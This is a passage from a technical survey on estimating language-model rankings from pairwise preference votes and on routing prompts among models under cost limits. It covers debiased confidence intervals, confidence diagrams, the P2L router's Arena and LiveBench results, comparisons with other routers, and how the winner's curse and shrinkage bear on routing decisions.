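| Bradley-Terry score | Debiased | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Rank centrality | Plug-in | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| Rank centrality | Debiased | 91 | 95 | 95 |

The coverage of plug-in intervals never exceeds 20%, and more prompts do not improve it. Debiasing cuts the estimation error by about half or more in every setting. Coverage of the debiased intervals is lowest for Bradley-Terry scores, probably because log-odds magnify small errors in probabilities near 0 or 1. This is a reason to prefer win rates for anyone who can choose the target.

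DMLRank can also use an automated judge by giving the judge's prediction to the classifier as an extra input. The classifier can then rely on a good judge and learn to ignore a poor one. Because human votes still correct the final estimate, a biased judge should not invalidate the interval. In the simulations, better judges led to smaller errors.

Another method chooses which pairs to show to human judges on a fixed budget. It favors pairs whose outcomes are hard to predict and have a large effect on the target. In simulations, it reduced errors only slightly compared with random choice, by 8% for win rates, 4% for Bradley-Terry scores and 15% for rank centrality, and the uncertainty ranges for the two ways of choosing overlapped in all three cases.

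*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* included a test on real votes, with 32,980 Arena prompts and 20 models, or about 170 votes per pair. The estimated rankings mostly agreed with an earlier published one, though the Bradley-Terry scores differed from it more than the other two targets did. The true scores are unknown, so this test can't measure coverage. But the plug-in intervals had almost no width, which is implausible with so few votes per pair. They presumably leave out the uncertainty in the predictions themselves, as does the standard error of an average over P2L's predictions.

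### Narrower intervals from shared abilities

With the Fisher random walk, the width of an interval for legal prompts depends on the number of legal votes. The low-rank model of Li and colleagues assumes that a few shared abilities generate the scores in all categories. If that is true, their method can give a narrower interval, because it also uses votes on mathematics prompts.

As an extreme example, suppose the results of many older models show that leads in law are always half as large as leads in mathematics. If a new model leads another by 0.8 in mathematics, with a standard error of 0.1, we would estimate its lead in law as 0.4, with a standard error of 0.05, even if nobody has compared the two models on a legal prompt. In practice, the factor of one half would have its own uncertainty. And if the new model were unusually good at law, the narrow interval around 0.4 would miss its true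 lead.

The method first fits a low-rank table of scores by model and category, then corrects it with weighted prediction errors, using only corrections that fit the low-rank structure. It can produce a confidence interval for one model's lead over another in a category, for a weighted average over categories, or for a win probability. The table can have more dimensions, such as language or type of user, which makes it a tensor.

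Uneven matchups complicate the correction. A vote between equal models has a Fisher information of 0.25, while a vote between models whose scores differ by 4 has 0.018. Li and colleagues show that these differences in information can interact with the low-rank structure and make the weights unstable. Their remedy, "score whitening", divides each prediction error by p(1 − p) so that every comparison counts as equally informative.

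Whitening makes the estimate sensitive to upsets, though. After whitening, a vote between equal models contributes an error of 2 in either direction, but a loss by a model with a lead of 4 contributes an error of about 56. A few careless votes on lopsided pairs could therefore have a large effect, unless they are a tiny fraction of the data.

The intervals apply to categories, not to individual prompts. Within "law", each model has the same score for a question about a parking fine as for one about a merger. If a company's legal work is unusual, an accurate interval for the whole category may not help it much.

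### Claims about every prompt in a domain

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models*, use kernel smoothing instead of a neural network. To estimate the scores at a prompt x, they fit a Bradley-Terry model that gives the most weight to votes on prompts whose embeddings are close to that of x. The bandwidth determines how far away a prompt can be and still count.

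The method assumes that scores change smoothly with the embedding, which makes it possible to build confidence bands. These are intervals around the score curves that, with a chosen probability, contain every model's true score at every prompt in the domain simultaneously. Their width again comes from a bootstrap with random normal multipliers, now based on the largest deviation over all models and prompts. Since the bands cover the whole domain, they also apply to individual prompts.

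To test whether A beats C at every prompt, Wang and colleagues check whether A's smallest estimated lead across the domain exceeds a critical value. In the constructed example, A leads C by 0.45 on average but by only 0.1 on coding prompts. If both estimates have the same standard error for a given number of votes, detecting the lead of 0.1 takes about 20 times as many votes as detecting the lead of 0.45. They use a similar test to check whether a model is among the top K at every prompt.

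The results for all pairs form a **confidence diagram**, in which a line connects a model to one below it if the higher model is significantly better on every prompt. A stepwise refinement like the one for rank sets can reveal further differences. With enough votes, the diagram for the constructed example would show A and B side by side above C. It would allow the orders A-B-C and B-A-C, and both occur, one on non-coding prompts and the other on coding prompts.

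A missing line is harder to interpret because it can mean either that the order changes within the domain, as for A and B, or that there are too few votes. Splitting the domain can help, since B should then rank clearly above A on coding prompts.

In a simulation with 20 models, three prompt features and 100 votes per compared pair, one diagram at the 90% level separated the models into three tiers, with the best model alone at the top, seven in the middle and twelve at the bottom. Over 50 repetitions, the ranks the diagrams allowed clustered around the true ones. In separate plots, the confidence bands covered the true scores almost everywhere. But Wang and colleagues report these results as plots rather than coverage percentages, so we cannot compare them directly with the figures for the debiased methods.

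The main weakness of kernel smoothing is that it needs far more data as the number of features grows. With d features and N votes, the smallest lead that the test can reliably detect shrinks roughly as N^(−2/(d+4)). Halving that lead takes about 6 times as many votes with one feature, 11 times with three, and 1,024 times with sixteen, compared with 4 times in a standard parametric model.

When Wang and colleagues applied the method to MMLU, they compressed embeddings of 1,536 numbers to 16 features. They had 100 comparisons per subject for each pair of models they compared. If prompts were spread evenly, a region spanning half the range of each feature would contain one prompt in 65,536. The estimates must therefore average over much of the domain, and they would probably miss a small group of questions on which the order of the models reverses. A conclusion that one model is better at every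 prompt would then depend more on the smoothness assumption than on the data.

The application compared five models in four medical and biological subjects, again with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4o mini consistently came first, and LLaMA-1 did worst overall. The order of the other three varied by subject. Alpaca did well in college biology, but GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 beat it in anatomy and clinical knowledge.

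### What is possible for a single prompt

None of these methods gives a valid interval for P2L's scores at a single prompt. Debiasing needs votes inside the domain, and a domain of one prompt usually has none. Kernel bands cover single prompts, but they replace the neural network with an estimator that works well only with a few features. Two common approximations could at least indicate which of P2L's scores are unreliable.

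One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several copies of the network, called an ensemble, from different starting points or on different samples of votes. Suppose five copies estimate A's lead at some prompt as 0.9, 0.2, −0.4, 0.6 and −0.1. The average is 0.24, but the copies disagree so much that a router should not rely on it. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because all the copies learn from the same voters with the same method and may share a bias. For example, they may all put A's lead at −0.5 when the truth is −0.7, and the spread between them does not reflect that shared error.

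The other approximation uses only the last layer. An analyst can treat h(x), the numbers from which P2L's last layer computes the scores, as fixed prompt features and calculate standard errors as in the linear model, without retraining the network. But these standard errors leave out uncertainty about h(x) itself. If h(x) doesn't capture what is unusual about a prompt, it will be similar to its values for ordinary training prompts, and the interval will be too narrow.

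The last layer also has many parameters. If h(x) contains 3,000 numbers, a plausible size for a network with several billion parameters, the last layer has about 387,000 free parameters for 130 models, or one for every four votes in P2L's training data. Fitting that many requires a penalty on large coefficients, which brings back the bias that the interval is supposed to account for.

The simulations by Zhang and colleagues measure coverage only for averages over a domain, so their good results do not apply to either approximation. One could test the approximations by simulating votes from known scores, retraining the network on those votes, and counting how often the intervals at individual prompts contain the true leads. The simulated scores would need to change abruptly between some similar prompts, because a network that smooths over such changes could still have good coverage on average.

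Until such tests exist, a safer option is to collect votes on prompts similar to the user's and debias the average lead of one model over the other across that group. With 1,000 direct votes between two evenly matched models, the standard error of that average would be about 0.06. The interval is valid for the group, so the user has to judge whether the prompt is typical of it.

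## Routing queries with prompt-dependent scores

A router has to pick a model for every prompt, even when no valid confidence interval is available for the scores. The simplest router treats the fitted scores as exact and picks the model with the highest fitted score. If that model is expensive, the router also has to decide which prompts justify its price.

### Choosing without a budget

If cost doesn't matter, the best choice is the model with the highest score at the prompt. The logistic function rises with the score difference, so this model has the best chance of winning whichever opponent it faces. In the constructed example, the router sends coding prompts to B and the rest to A. On the half-and-half traffic, it wins 58.4% of votes against A, 54.9% against B and 69.0% against C.

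The same choice is right under the grounded Rao-Kupper model, because a higher score raises a language model's chance of winning and lowers its chances of losing and of getting a "both bad" vote.

### Choosing with a limit on cost

Suppose that an answer costs 0.2 cents from A, 1.0 cent from B and 0.1 cents from C, and that the router may spend 0.6 cents per prompt. It can't afford B for every coding prompt, but it can use B for some of them. Frick and colleagues therefore let the router choose at random, using model m with probability π_m. At a given prompt x, the expected win rate of model m is

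w_m(x) = Σ_a q_a σ(θ_m(x) − θ_a(x)),

where q_a is the share of votes in which the opponent is model a. The best probabilities solve this problem:

maximize Σ_m π_m w_m(x)

subject to Σ_m π_m c_m ≤ C, Σ_m π_m = 1, and π_m ≥ 0 for every m,

where c_m is the cost of model m and C is the budget. This is a linear program, since the goal and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknown probabilities, and standard software solves it quickly. There is always a best solution that uses at most two models. The table shows some options for coding prompts when the opponent is always C.

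| Choice on coding prompts | Cost in cents | Wins against C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always C | 0.1 | 50.0% |
| Always A | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| B five times in nine, otherwise C | 0.6 | 60.6% |
| A and B equally often | 0.6 | 60.7% |
| Always B | 1.0 (over budget) | 69.0% |

The solution is an equal mix of A and B. The router treats B as certainly better and randomizes only because of the budget.

When there is a budget, the best mix of models can depend on the opponents. Against a strong opponent with a score of 1.5, A wins only slightly more often than C. Using the cheaper C leaves more money for B, so the mix of B and C becomes very slightly better than the mix of A and B.

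### Why the best win rate also gives the best score

A developer might instead want the router to rank as high as possible on a leaderboard that treats it as a single model. Frick and colleagues prove that both goals lead to the same router, even though a mixture of models does not follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

Since maximum likelihood matches predicted wins to actual wins, a router with an overall win rate of R has a score θ_R that satisfies

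Σ_a q_a σ(θ_R − θ_a(x)) = R.

The left side always increases with θ_R, so a router with a higher win rate also has a higher score, and the same router maximizes both. This result assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds at every prompt, so it would fail if the models beat one another in a cycle.

The developer can also use the equation to predict the router's score before deploying it, by computing R from the fitted scores and then searching for the θ_R that makes the two sides equal. With C as the only opponent, the equal mix of A and B wins 60.7% of votes on coding prompts, so its lead over C is ln(0.607/0.393) ≈ 0.44. C's score is −0.3, so the router's score is about 0.14, slightly below the average of A's and B's scores, which is 0.15.

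The same calculation works for a whole leaderboard, using average win rates and the opponents' global scores. If the router without a budget meets A, B and C equally often on the half-and-half traffic, its predicted global score is about 0.45, which is 35 points above B, the best single model. This prediction will tend to be too high, because a router that picks the highest estimate often picks a model whose score is overestimated.

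### A budget for each prompt or for the average

Frick and colleagues describe C as a limit on average cost, but their linear program applies it to each prompt separately. The average is only over the router's random choice of model for that prompt, so money saved on one prompt cannot pay for a better answer to another. Most users presumably care about the total bill. The difference can be large, as in the example when half the prompts are about coding and the opponent is model C.

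| Limit of 0.6 cents | Coding | Non-coding | Average cost | Wins against C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On every prompt | A and B equally often | A | 0.4 cents | 64.9% |
| On the average | B | A | 0.6 cents | 69.0% |

On non-coding prompts, the best model costs 0.2 cents. The per-prompt rule does not allow the remaining 0.4 cents to be spent on other prompts, so a third of the budget is left unspent.

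Raising the per-prompt limit to 1.0 cent would solve the problem here, but not in general. Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally common, and B's win rate is higher than A's by 16.5 percentage points on the first kind and 2 points on the second. With a limit of 0.6 cents on every prompt, the router uses B half the time on both kinds and gains 4.6 points on average over always using A. Sending all prompts of the first kind to B and all of the second to A costs the same and gains 8.25 points.

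The best rule for an average budget puts a price λ on money, measured in win rate per cent spent. At each prompt, the router picks the model with the largest value of

w_m(x) − λc_m.

To see why this is optimal, suppose that this rule has an average win rate W and spends exactly the budget C. Take any other router that has a win rate W′ and spends C′, with C′ no larger than C. The rule maximizes win rate minus λ times cost at every prompt, so it also does so on average:

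W − λC ≥ W′ − λC′.

Rearranging gives W ≥ W′ + λ(C − C′). Since λ and C − C′ are not negative, W ≥ W′, so no router within the budget wins more often.

In the example, switching from A to B on coding prompts raises the win rate by 16.5 percentage points and costs 0.8 cents more, a gain of 20.6 points per extra cent. So B is worth using on coding prompts only if λ is below 20.6. The other rows are calculated the same way.

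| λ, in percentage points per cent spent | Coding | Non-coding | Average cost | Wins against C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 20.6 | B | A | 0.60 cents | 69.0% |
| 20.6 to 25 | A | A | 0.20 cents | 60.7% |
| 25 to 190 | C | A | 0.15 cents | 59.5% |
| Above 190 | C | C | 0.10 cents | 50.0% |

When the budget falls between two rows, the router sets λ to the boundary value, at which two models tie on some prompts, and splits those prompts between the two models. With an average budget of 0.4 cents, for example, λ is 20.6 and the router sends half of the coding prompts to A and half to B. *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (2026) proves for a related problem that an optimal router splits a class of prompts only among options that tie in this way.

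The rule also applies to scores other than Bradley-Terry. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) derives it for any measure of loss, with the router choosing the model that minimizes expected loss plus λ times cost. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) proves that whenever the budget limits the router's choices, some value of λ gives a router that spends exactly that budget.

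A developer can choose λ by testing values on a sample of past prompts until the average cost matches the budget. This value may need adjusting if the traffic changes, and the cost of an answer is uncertain until the model has finished writing it. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) addresses both problems for a fixed total budget. Its router predicts whether each answer will be short, medium or long, and updates λ after every call using the latest charge and a moving average of recent charges.

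### The January 2025 trial on Arena

From January 19 to 27, 2025, Frick and colleagues ran four P2L routers on Arena. The routers were based on networks with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and each could choose among 34 models with no limit on cost. The routers competed against public models and received 8,616 votes in total.

All four routers scored higher than the best single model, Gemini-exp-1206, which had 1,364 points. The router with 1.5 billion parameters did best, with 1,389. Its 25-point lead corresponds to winning only about 53.6% of votes against Gemini-exp-1206.

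The larger routers generally did better, and Frick and colleagues attribute the unusually high score of the 1.5-billion-parameter version to chance. If the votes were evenly divided, each router received about 2,150, which gives its score a standard error of at least 7 points. Among four equally good routers, the highest score would then be about 8 points above their average by chance. A typical P2L router therefore probably led Gemini by less than 25 points, but luck alone is unlikely to have put all four ahead.

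The advantage was larger when models were compared by their lowest category score, where the best router was 51 points ahead of the best single model. This is expected if the router avoids models in the categories where they are weak. The 7-billion-parameter router sent 31% of mathematics prompts and 2% of creative writing prompts to OpenAI's o1. It sent 14% of mathematics prompts and 37% of creative writing prompts to Gemini-exp-1206.

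The trial is good evidence that P2L's scores contain useful information about individual prompts, because the votes came after training and people judged the answers the router delivered. However, the prompts and voters came from the same site as the training data, so a company with different users might see a smaller gain.

### The results with a cost limit

Frick and colleagues also tested the linear program on Arena with seven models, ranging from Gemini 1.5 Flash to o1-mini. They set five budgets from about 0.2 to 1.2 cents per query and also ran it with no budget. The 7-billion-parameter router scored higher than single models of similar cost, both overall and in creative writing, where the single models ranked quite differently.

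Prompt-to-Leaderboard estimated each model's cost, c_m, by multiplying its price per output token by the average length of its answers on Arena. This ignores the cost of reading the prompt and assumes that a model costs the same for a one-line question as for a long program. Replacing c_m with a predicted cost c_m(x) for each prompt would fix this without changing the method. The linear program also applied the budget to each prompt separately, and limiting the average cost across prompts instead might have given even better results for the same money.

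### Arena's own router

Before releasing Max in February 2026, Arena tested an experimental version that ranked first overall with 1,500 points and also led the coding, mathematics and expert categories. The released version takes response time into account. In testing, a version that did so scored 1,495 and began answering more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. The five-point difference corresponds to less than one percentage point in win rate, so most users would probably accept it for the faster response. The price rule can also be applied to response time by replacing cents with seconds.

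Max gained search, image and front-end coding abilities in May 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). Arena's *Multimodal Max* reports that the version for prompts that include images sent 62% of them to one model, gpt-5.2-chat-latest. Routing the other 38% to other models raised Max's score by 12 points. That gain corresponds to an increase in win rate of 1.7 percentage points over all prompts, or about 4.5 percentage points on the prompts sent to other models. Max scored only 3 points higher than the best single model, but it was more than 20 seconds faster.

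Max came second in both image-editing categories, where it was faster than the winner. Arena compares Max only with the models available to it when Max was last trained and evaluated, so these results don't show how Max compares with newer models. Arena also owns the leaderboard and trains Max on the leaderboard's votes, which gives Max an advantage there over routers built elsewhere.

### LiveBench

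Users may prefer a wrong answer, so Frick and colleagues also tested P2L on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objectively checkable answers. The routers chose among 14 models.

| Model | LiveBench score |
| --- | --- |
| P2L router, 7 billion parameters | 59.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 59.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 59.0 |
| P2L router, 1.5 billion parameters | 58.4 |
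| P2L router, 3 billion parameters | 57.8 |
| P2L router, 0.5 billion parameters | 57.0 |
| ChatGPT-4o (November 2024) | 49.4 |

The lead of 0.1 points is about one question in 1,000, far too small to show that the router is better than Claude. If the router and Claude differed in correctness on just 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point. The smaller routers all scored below both versions of Claude, although Frick and colleagues write that even the 1.5-billion-parameter router matches or exceeds the top single models.

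A user of the global leaderboard might have chosen the November version of ChatGPT-4o, which was among the highest-ranked models on Arena at the time but scored almost 10 points below the best router on LiveBench. Although P2L was trained only on votes, it mostly avoided models that were popular but less accurate on these questions.

Choosing a model for each category would also have improved little on Claude. Sending each of LiveBench's six categories to the model that did best in it would have given an overall score of 60.5. To do much better, a router would have to distinguish between questions within a category.

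Frick and colleagues also tested the router on LiveBench with price limits from $2 to $15 per million tokens. At each limit, it scored about as well as or better than the best single model within that limit. It gained most when the budget allowed occasional use of an expensive model.

### Routers that do not rank all the models

Much of the work on routing has a narrower goal than ranking all the models for each prompt. *RouteLLM* (2024), an influential early example, chooses between one strong model and one weak one. It learns to predict the probability that the strong model wins on a given prompt. Its training data consists of 80,000 Arena votes and 120,000 synthetic examples, according to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025).

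With only two models, the price rule becomes a threshold, and the router uses the strong model if its gain in win rate exceeds λ times the extra cost. RouteLLM tests four ways of predicting the win probability. One is a Bradley-Terry fit that gives more weight to votes on similar prompts, much like the kernel smoothing of Wang and colleagues. The others are a matrix factorization and two language models trained as classifiers. The main limitation is that a choice between strong and weak models cannot take advantage of several strong models that are good at different things.

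*Scalable Prompt Routing via Fine-Grained Latent Task Discovery* (Zhang, Adeshina and colleagues, 2026) introduced FineRouter, which chooses among many models without using pairwise votes. A language model first writes a one-sentence description of the task in each training prompt. FineRouter then groups prompts that have similar descriptions and on which similar models do well. This produced 332 task types, with an average of 3.6 candidate models each. Some types are specific enough to separate symbolic mathematics, which went to two Llama models, from word problems, which went to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

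For a new prompt, FineRouter identifies the task type, predicts the quality of each model's answer, and combines this prediction with the model's typical quality on that type of task. The quality scores come from a reward model, which graded answers from all 11 candidate models to about 279,000 training prompts. This required 11 answers per prompt, or around 3 million in total, whereas each vote used to train P2L requires only two.

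FineRouter averaged 79.9 on ten benchmarks, compared with 79.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best single model, and 67.4 for a version of RouteLLM. It also matched Claude's quality at less than half the cost. The cost saving is more convincing than the 0.3-point lead, which depends on a single question. All reported scores on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, are multiples of 1/19, so the test set apparently contained just 19 of its questions. FineRouter got 13 right and Claude got 12, and that one question changes the ten-benchmark average by 0.5 points, more than FineRouter's lead.

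FineRouter's 332 learned task types may not matter much. A simpler router that chose a model from the task type alone scored 79.7 with the learned types and 79.5 with ten broad, predefined ones. The gap was wider on the reward model's scale, at 0.637 against 0.623, but that reward model was also used to train FineRouter. The study did not include P2L.

### Independent comparisons

Developers usually test their own router against a few others, using models and questions they chose themselves. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routers on the same data, but did not include P2L. When routing among 13 leading models, the best routers improved on GPT-5's accuracy by up to 4%, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several routers failed to beat GPT-5.

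One of these, the commercial router OpenRouter, had 24.7% lower accuracy, but it chose from a different and much larger set of models. In a separate test with 20 small models, the best routers did about as well as sending all the queries in each dataset to the model that was best on that dataset, so their gains may come mostly from recognizing broad subjects such as mathematics or code.

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant comparison for P2L, testing 21 methods on five benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy without a cost limit.

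| Router | How it chooses | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zooter | Learns to predict which model gives the best answer | 77.01% |
| kNN | Looks up which models did well on similar questions | 76.95% |
| P2L | Predicts Bradley-Terry scores | 76.50% |

P2L ranked tenth of the 20 methods with a complete average, but was only half a percentage point behind the best. It was also close to the leaders when costs were included. For example, on the benchmark that Lu and colleagues built, it scored 31.06 with accuracy and cost weighted equally, and the best router scored 31.25.

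Lu and colleagues retrained P2L on benchmark scores rather than testing the models trained on Arena votes. In their main comparison, they used fixed embeddings instead of fine-tuning the whole language model. For their own benchmark, they also had every candidate model's result on every question, so averaging results on similar questions works well. With Arena's data, a router has to combine single votes on many prompts while allowing for the strength of each opponent. The Bradley-Terry model is designed for that problem, which these benchmarks don't test.

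Lu and colleagues expanded their training set from 23,000 to 302,000 questions, used a larger text encoder and trained eight routers, including P2L, end to end. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.24 percentage points, to 69.4%. But kNN also reached 69.4% with the larger data set and encoder, without training the encoder.

All the routers scored far below an "oracle" that knows in advance which models will answer each question correctly. The gap between the oracle and the best router ranged from about 11 to 29 percentage points. More than half of the gap came from hard questions, which about a third of the models or fewer answered correctly. On these questions, the routers still mostly chose the models that were best overall.

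An oracle can also benefit from lucky answers, which no router could predict. Lu and colleagues checked this on their own benchmark by drawing ten answers from each model and counting a model as correct only if most of its answers were. About 93% of the gap remained, so on questions with a correct answer, models seem to have consistent strengths that routers fail to predict from the question. For human preferences, by contrast, Fradkin and colleagues found that the variation between one model's answers was about as large as the advantage from routing.

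Later methods have made some progress. *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference* (November 2026) introduces a router called PISA and compares it with four others on four benchmarks, using hypervolume, which summarizes a router's performance across a range of costs. PISA scored 37.4, the next-best router 35.8 and kNN 34.4. On data unlike the training data, PISA's score fell to 22.9 and the next-best router's to 21.3, so the change in the kind of prompt affected scores much more than the choice between these two routers.

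Lu and colleagues suggest giving a router the beginning of each model's answer before it selects a model. This could reveal difficulties that are not apparent from the prompt, but it would add cost and delay because several models would have to start answering every prompt.

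## Routing when the ranking is uncertain

The routers described so far treat fitted scores as exact. Avelar Menendez and colleagues suggest routing to a model when the votes show that it is better for that kind of prompt, and deciding by cost, speed or robustness when the ranking is too uncertain to do so. They warn that acting on differences the votes don't support can cause needless switching between models, but they don't test their advice in a router.

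Researchers in health care have argued for the opposite rule. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, argue that anyone forced to decide should choose the option with the highest expected utility, whatever the p-value. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, applied similar reasoning to the choice of medical technologies. A router is also forced to decide, because it must choose a model for every prompt.

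### Acting on an unresolved lead

In the constructed example, A's fitted lead over B on non-coding prompts is 0.4, with a standard error of 0.2. Under a flat prior, which treats all leads as equally plausible before any votes are seen, A is better than B with probability 97.7%. Yet the simultaneous interval for the lead, −0.07 to 0.87, includes zero, so the pair is unresolved.

If the two models cost the same and mistakes in either direction are equally bad, the router should choose A. Averaged over the plausible leads, A scores 0.002 below the better model, and B scores 0.402 below it. A wider interval around the same estimate would not change the choice, since even with a standard error of 2, A would be better with probability 58%.

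This conclusion does not depend on the flat prior. Suppose the true lead is 0.4 and we repeatedly collect new sets of votes. A router that follows the fitted scores picks A 97.7% of the time. A router that requires a resolved lead picks A only 36% of the time, because the estimate has to exceed 0.47. If it otherwise picks B, which is slightly cheaper, it loses an average of 6.3 percentage points of win rate, compared with 0.2 for the first router. The second router does better only if the models are so close in quality that the saving matters more than the difference.

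Intervals can still help by bounding the loss from a chosen action, and *Certified Decisions* (2025) treats them as certificates of that bound. In the example, the bounds favor A because, with 95% confidence, A is at most 0.07 worse than B, while B could be 0.87 worse than A.

Two models may differ greatly in quality even when their ranking is unresolved. If the interval for a lead runs from −0.04 to 0.04, the models are nearly interchangeable and the router can choose the cheaper one. If it runs from −1 to 1, one model may be much better, and collecting more votes could settle which. The predicted win rate is about 50% in both cases. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more data could remove it, and aleatoric if it comes from randomness that would remain. According to *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), papers on routing rarely separate the two.

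### Prices, switching costs and serious errors

When one model costs more, the size of its lead matters as well as the direction. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, gives a rule for deciding whether to adopt an innovation at a known cost. The rule first shrinks the estimated benefit toward zero:

shrunken estimate = estimate / (1 + (s/σ₀)²),

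where s is the standard error and σ₀ is the typical size of true benefits. It then compares the result with the cost. With a cost of $10,000 and σ₀ = $100,000, an estimated benefit of $10,100 is enough if the standard error is $10,000. If the standard error is $100,000, the estimate has to exceed $20,000.

If true leads between A and B are typically about 0.3 in size, the fitted lead of 0.4 shrinks to 0.28, and A's predicted win rate against B falls from 59.9% to 56.9%. Unlike in the previous section, A costs more than B here. The table shows which model each rule chooses, depending on how much win rate the extra money could buy elsewhere.

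| Value of A's extra cost | Fitted lead | Shrunken lead | A only if resolved, otherwise the cheaper model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 percentage points | A | A | B |
| 8 percentage points | A | B | B |
| 12 percentage points | B | B | B |

The uncertainty changes the decision in the middle row, where A's gain is worth its price only if we treat the fitted lead as exact. The decision does not depend on whether the interval excludes zero. With a tight budget, for example, the price rule from the previous section sends coding prompts to A or C because B is too expensive, even though B's lead over both is resolved.

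A switching cost increases the lead that another model needs to justify a switch. Markovic-Voronov, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Batch-Level Query Routing for Large Language Models*, note that moving a conversation to another model loses the first model's stored computations and may make the answers inconsistent. A company may also face a one-off cost for testing and contracts. If moving from B to A costs as much as 5,000 extra wins are worth, the shrunken lead implies that the company would recover the cost after about 73,000 non-coding prompts. A company that expects fewer prompts should stay with B. If the company can wait, it may be worth collecting more votes before paying a cost it can't recover.

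One routing error can also be worse than the other. Suppose B is a hospital's established model, and wrongly replacing it with A is k times as bad as wrongly keeping it. With the flat prior, A is the right choice if k is below 0.977/0.023, or about 43. With the prior used for shrinkage, the limit is about 20. Requiring a lead of 2.35 standard errors, as the simultaneous interval does, makes sense under the flat prior only if k is about 105. Few everyday prompts involve such an imbalance. For those that do, preference votes are a poor guide because a model can win most votes and still make more dangerous mistakes.

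### The winner's curse

Even when the router chooses well, the fitted score of the model it chooses tends to be too high. Suppose 34 models are equally good on some prompt, and their fitted scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. On average, the highest fitted score is about 0.42 above the true level, or 73 Arena points. The chosen model's predicted win rate against a typical competitor would then be 60%, but its actual win rate would be 50%.

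This is the winner's curse, which decision analysts also call the optimizer's curse. Each model's error averages zero, but the model with the highest score tends to have a large positive error. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from James Smith and Robert Winkler's original 2006 paper, in which the best-looking of three equally good options falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard errors. With 34 options, the average shortfall is about 2.1 standard errors. Equal options are an extreme case, though. Smith and Winkler (2007) report in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* that the shortfall shrinks as the true values move apart.

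Unlike a leaderboard, which picks one winner overall, a router picks one for each prompt, so the bias doesn't average out over many prompts. In the example with equal models, the router's choices do no harm because any model would do equally well, but the forecast of its score is too high. A developer who predicts the router's score from the fitted scores could expect a lead of dozens of points and find none after launch.

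Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on 14 benchmark leaderboards. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far the winner's score on each sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After rescaling for sample size, they estimated that top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. The estimate for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 increases in its top score in 2025 were smaller than that.

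Xu and colleagues also checked the correction by choosing winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average difference between the winners' scores on the two halves from 2.38 points to 0.73. They caution that their method can overcorrect when the differences between models are about as large as the noise.

### Shrinkage and held-out votes

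Shrinkage reduces the winner's curse by pulling noisy scores toward a common value. Empirical Bayes estimates σ₀, the typical size of true differences, from the data. If the 34 fitted scores have a standard deviation of 0.36 and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, then σ₀ is √(0.36² − 0.2²) ≈ 0.3, and each score moves about 31% of the way to the average. If the fitted scores have a standard deviation of only 0.2, errors explain all of the variation, and shrinkage moves every score to the average.

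When all the scores have the same standard error, shrinking them toward a common average keeps their order and changes only the forecast. When the standard errors differ, shrinking can also change the order. Suppose an established model is 0.3 above average with a standard error of 0.1, and a new one is 0.5 above average with a standard error of 0.4. With σ₀ = 0.3, their scores shrink to 0.27 and 0.18, so the router should use the established model.

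The right value to shrink a score toward depends on what else we know about the model. If a model has many votes overall but few on legal prompts, it is better to shrink its legal score toward its own global score than toward the average of all models. A neural network such as P2L already smooths its scores during training, so shrinking them again as if they were unbiased could shrink them too much.

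A developer can use held-out votes to check a router without needing a prior. The developer fixes the router, finds the votes that include the model it would have picked, and counts how often that model won. If all pairs were equally common among P2L's 41,507 held-out votes on 34 models, about 2,400 would include the router's choice, enough to estimate the router's win rate to within about 2 percentage points. Votes on over-represented pairs would need smaller weights.

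The check has to use actual votes, not predictions from a second model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a misspecified model predicts a nearly optimal outcome for the chosen action, which actually achieves nothing, even with sample splitting. A linear router could fail in a similar way if tag effects aren't additive, because models fitted to separate halves of the votes may overrate the same language model on the same prompts.

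### Routers that use uncertainty

The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) explains that many routers described as "uncertainty-based" generate an answer first, then call a stronger model if that answer looks doubtful. Routers that act on uncertainty about which model is best, the subject of this section, are less common.

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues test routing under uncertainty most directly. They predict each model's benchmark score for a question, refit the predictor on 100 resampled training sets, and route using the 10th percentile of the predictions instead of the original estimate. This penalizes models whose predicted scores vary a lot between refits. The table shows the effect on accuracy for two collections of benchmark questions, one with 20 candidate models and one with 11.

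| Predictor | 20 models | 11 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | Higher | No significant difference |
| 5 most similar questions | Significantly higher | Up to 1.7% higher |
| 40 most similar questions | About the same | Up to 14.4% higher |

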